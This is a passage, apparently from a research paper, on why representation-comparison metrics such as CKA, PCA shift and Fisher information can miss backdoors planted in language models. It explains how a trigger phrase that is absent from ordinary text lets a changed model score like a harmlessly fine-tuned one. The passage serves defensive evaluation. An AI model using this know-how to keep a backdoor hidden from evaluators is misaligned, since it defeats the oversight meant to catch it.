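Scrambling 1% of the inputs gives 0.98, and scrambling 5% gives 0.90. In the noise study, clean models with different seeds scored as low as 0.890, so neither change would stand out from variation of that size.

CKA depends more on the size of a change in the activations than on its importance to the output. If a layer has 50 equally strong directions and the activations for 1% of the inputs all shift by the same vector, CKA is 0.99 when that vector is as long as a typical activation vector and 0.14 when it is ten times as long. A backdoor can change an answer without shifting the activations by the longer vector.

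PCA shift and Fisher information also average over inputs. If the activations for 1% of inputs move by 10 units in the same direction, the layer's average activation moves by only 0.1. An evaluator can avoid this dilution by measuring the change for each input separately and examining the largest changes. As with a search over layers, the fair baseline is the largest change on the same inputs after harmless fine-tuning.

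This still requires at least one affected input in the probe set. If one ordinary text in 10,000 is affected, 1,000 random texts have about a 10% chance of including an affected one, and 30,000 have about a 95% chance. If the behaviour depends on a particular phrase that never occurs in ordinary text, even millions of texts may not include it. All the scores can then match those from harmless fine-tuning, even though the model behaves differently whenever the phrase appears.
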